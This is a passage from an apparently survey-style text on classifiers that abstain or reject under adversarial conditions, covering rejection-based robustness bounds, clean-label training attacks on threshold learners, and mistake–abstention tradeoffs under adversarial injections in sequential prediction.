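| Freeway | harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| BipedalWalker | motor torque cut to 40% | 1.6% | 51% |

These gains depend on an expert who can take over at any time without penalty, and the theory does not bound how often the expert takes over in the new environment. Choosing the policies carefully clearly helped only on Pendulum, where the chosen set left 0.2% of the gap open at 5% handovers and a random set of the same size left 27%. On the other four tasks, random sets and a simple vote among policies did about as well. After a single shove at the start of a BipedalWalker episode, the handovers closed none of the gap, because the later states looked familiar.

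### Small changes to an input

Another kind of adversary starts from an ordinary input and may change it by at most a distance r. Many studies count rejecting any changed input as a success, which rewards classifiers that reject too much. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested one such classifier for handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.4. They found that for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one version changed by 0.02 or less. They therefore require the classifier to correctly label inputs changed by up to a·r, where a is between 0 and 1, and allow it to reject only inputs changed by more than that.

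For two classes, they take any classifier and reject every input within a distance u·r of its decision boundary, where u is also between 0 and 1. They prove that the adversary can defeat this selective classifier on at most as many inputs as it could defeat the original one with changes of size

max((a + u)·r, (1 − u)·r).

An adversary can defeat the selective classifier by getting a wrong label accepted or by causing a rejection. If a change of size r gets a wrong label accepted, the changed input must lie more than u·r beyond the boundary, so a change of size (1 − u)·r would have fooled the original classifier. If a change of size a·r causes a rejection, the boundary is at most u·r from the changed input, so a change of size (a + u)·r would have fooled the original classifier.

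Suppose the original classifier labels every input correctly and every input is at least 0.75r from the boundary. With u = 0.25, the selective classifier still labels an input correctly after any change of up to 0.5r, and it either rejects the input or labels it correctly after larger changes of up to r. Without rejection, the adversary could change the label of any input less than r from the boundary. Rejection helps here because the original classifier is already robust to changes of 0.75r. Without that robustness, the theorem would guarantee little, and Chen and colleagues show that no better bound holds in general.

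The distance to the boundary is measured in the input space, so an input can have a high score margin and still be very close to the boundary if the network's scores change steeply. Computing the distance exactly is hard, so Chen and colleagues' method searches near each input for a point with a different label and rejects the input if it finds one. The search can miss such points, so the theorem does not cover the trained classifier.

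They compared this rule with a confidence threshold on the same network, after training it to resist small changes. Each rule rejected about 1% of the correctly labelled unchanged images of handwritten digits (MNIST), and about 5% on the other two datasets. The table shows the share of images on which an attack produced an accepted wrong label or the unchanged image was already wrong or rejected:

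| Data | Confidence threshold, changes as in training | Search near the input, changes as in training | Confidence threshold, larger changes | Search near the input, larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.0% | 4.2% | 100% | 13.3% |
| SVHN | 47.1% | 38.0% | 87.4% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 42.9% | 84.9% | 78.1% |

The attacks took each rule into account, but stronger attacks could raise any of these figures, as they did for many earlier defences. The search also does not always do better than the confidence threshold. When rejecting moderately changed images is penalized, the search's loss on MNIST rises to 13.0%, against 7.5% for the threshold.

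### Training examples with correct labels can still mislead

An adversary can also change which classifier the learner picks by adding examples to the training data, even if their labels are correct. Suppose the true threshold is 0.55, the nearest training examples are at 0.48 and 0.61, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between them, at 0.545. It labels an input at 0.56 correctly. If the adversary adds an example at 0.54 with its correct label, 0, the learner's threshold moves to 0.575 and it labels the input at 0.56 incorrectly.

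This attack does not hurt the strategy of predicting only where all consistent classifiers agree, because correctly labeled examples can only remove wrong classifiers. The strategy still makes no errors, and its coverage cannot shrink. Rejectron also keeps its guarantees if n of the training examples are ordinary and the weight in step 2 exceeds the total number of training examples.

The problem is harder when training and prediction happen together, as in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty, 2023). In each of T rounds, the learner sees either a clean input, drawn from a fixed distribution, or one injected by an adversary. The learner answers or abstains and then sees the correct label, but never learns which inputs the adversary injected. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, while an abstention counts only if the input was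 clean.

For thresholds, the agreement strategy solves this problem. After i clean inputs, it abstains on the next one with probability at most 2/(i + 1), and injected inputs can only narrow the gap in which it abstains. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes no mistakes and abstains on at most about 20 clean inputs on average. For families with an infinite star number, such as intervals, it may abstain on nearly every clean input.

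A learner that knows the clean distribution can avoid this by accepting a few mistakes. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, measure the remaining uncertainty with one number. For thresholds, it is 1 + βg, where g is the probability that a clean input falls in the gap and β is a constant the operator chooses. For each new input, the algorithm calculates what this number would become under each label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current number, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the higher value, so a mistake cuts the number by at least a quarter.

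The number starts at 1 + β at most and never falls below 1, so with β = 10,000 the algorithm can make at most 32 mistakes. It abstains only if g is below 1/β, which on average happens on at most one clean input in 10,000 rounds. For a family with VC dimension V, the limits are V·log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes and an average of 2T/β abstentions on clean inputs. With V = 3 and β = T = 10,000, these limits are 96 mistakes and an average of two abstentions.

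### The cost of not knowing the clean distribution

The learner rarely knows the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that without this knowledge, the sum of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs can be of order √T, even for a family with VC dimension 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree, and only nodes on one hidden path from the root have label 1. The T rounds form √T blocks. In each block, the inputs are children of one node on the path, and only one of its roughly √T children has label 1.

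Until that child appears, every answer has about a 1/√T chance of being wrong. Abstaining also has an expected loss of 1/√T, because one block, chosen at random, contains the clean inputs, the adversary injects the rest, and the learner cannot tell which block is clean. Either way, the loss adds up to order √T over T rounds.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method whose error grows more slowly than the number of rounds T for every family with finite VC dimension V. It works if the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance, and both kinds of error grow like T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues lower the total to order √(VT), which matches the lower bound they prove for general V. For V = 1 and T = 10,000, the order of the error falls from 1,000 to 100. The √(VT) bound also holds, up to a constant factor, if the learner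 sees no label after abstaining.

An adversary who reacts to earlier rounds is harder to handle. Against such an adversary, Blanchard and colleagues' bounds for linear classifiers in p dimensions over T rounds include a term of order p⁵(log T)⁵. With two dimensions and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million before any constant factor, so the bound is useless at that scale.

### Noisy and false labels

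These bounds assume noise-free labels, because the algorithms permanently discard any classifier that contradicts a label. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some of the 2023 proofs and extends the approach to thresholds with randomly flipped labels. The adversary chooses inputs, but the same random process labels all inputs. With noise, a single label no longer rules out a threshold, so the learner has to decide when it has enough evidence to do so. Heinzler bounds the expected mistakes and the abstentions on clean inputs for thresholds, but not for general families of classifiers.

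Goldwasser and colleagues analyze Rejectron under a weaker assumption that allows false labels from any source, including an adversary. Some classifier in the family must disagree with at most a fraction ν of the labels in both the training and the test distribution. No method can then guarantee that its error rate on test inputs and its rejection rate on ordinary inputs are both below √(ν/8), however many examples it has. This limit is 7.1% for ν = 4% and 3.5% for ν = 1%. A version of Rejectron comes close to it.

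The limit does not apply if each label is wrong with probability at most ν < 1/2 and the true rule belongs to the family. Rejectron can then keep guarantees similar to those it has without noise, but it needs extra examples of order Vn²/(δ²(1 − 2ν)²). With V = 3, n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and ν = 20%, this comes to about 830 million examples, ignoring logarithms and constants.
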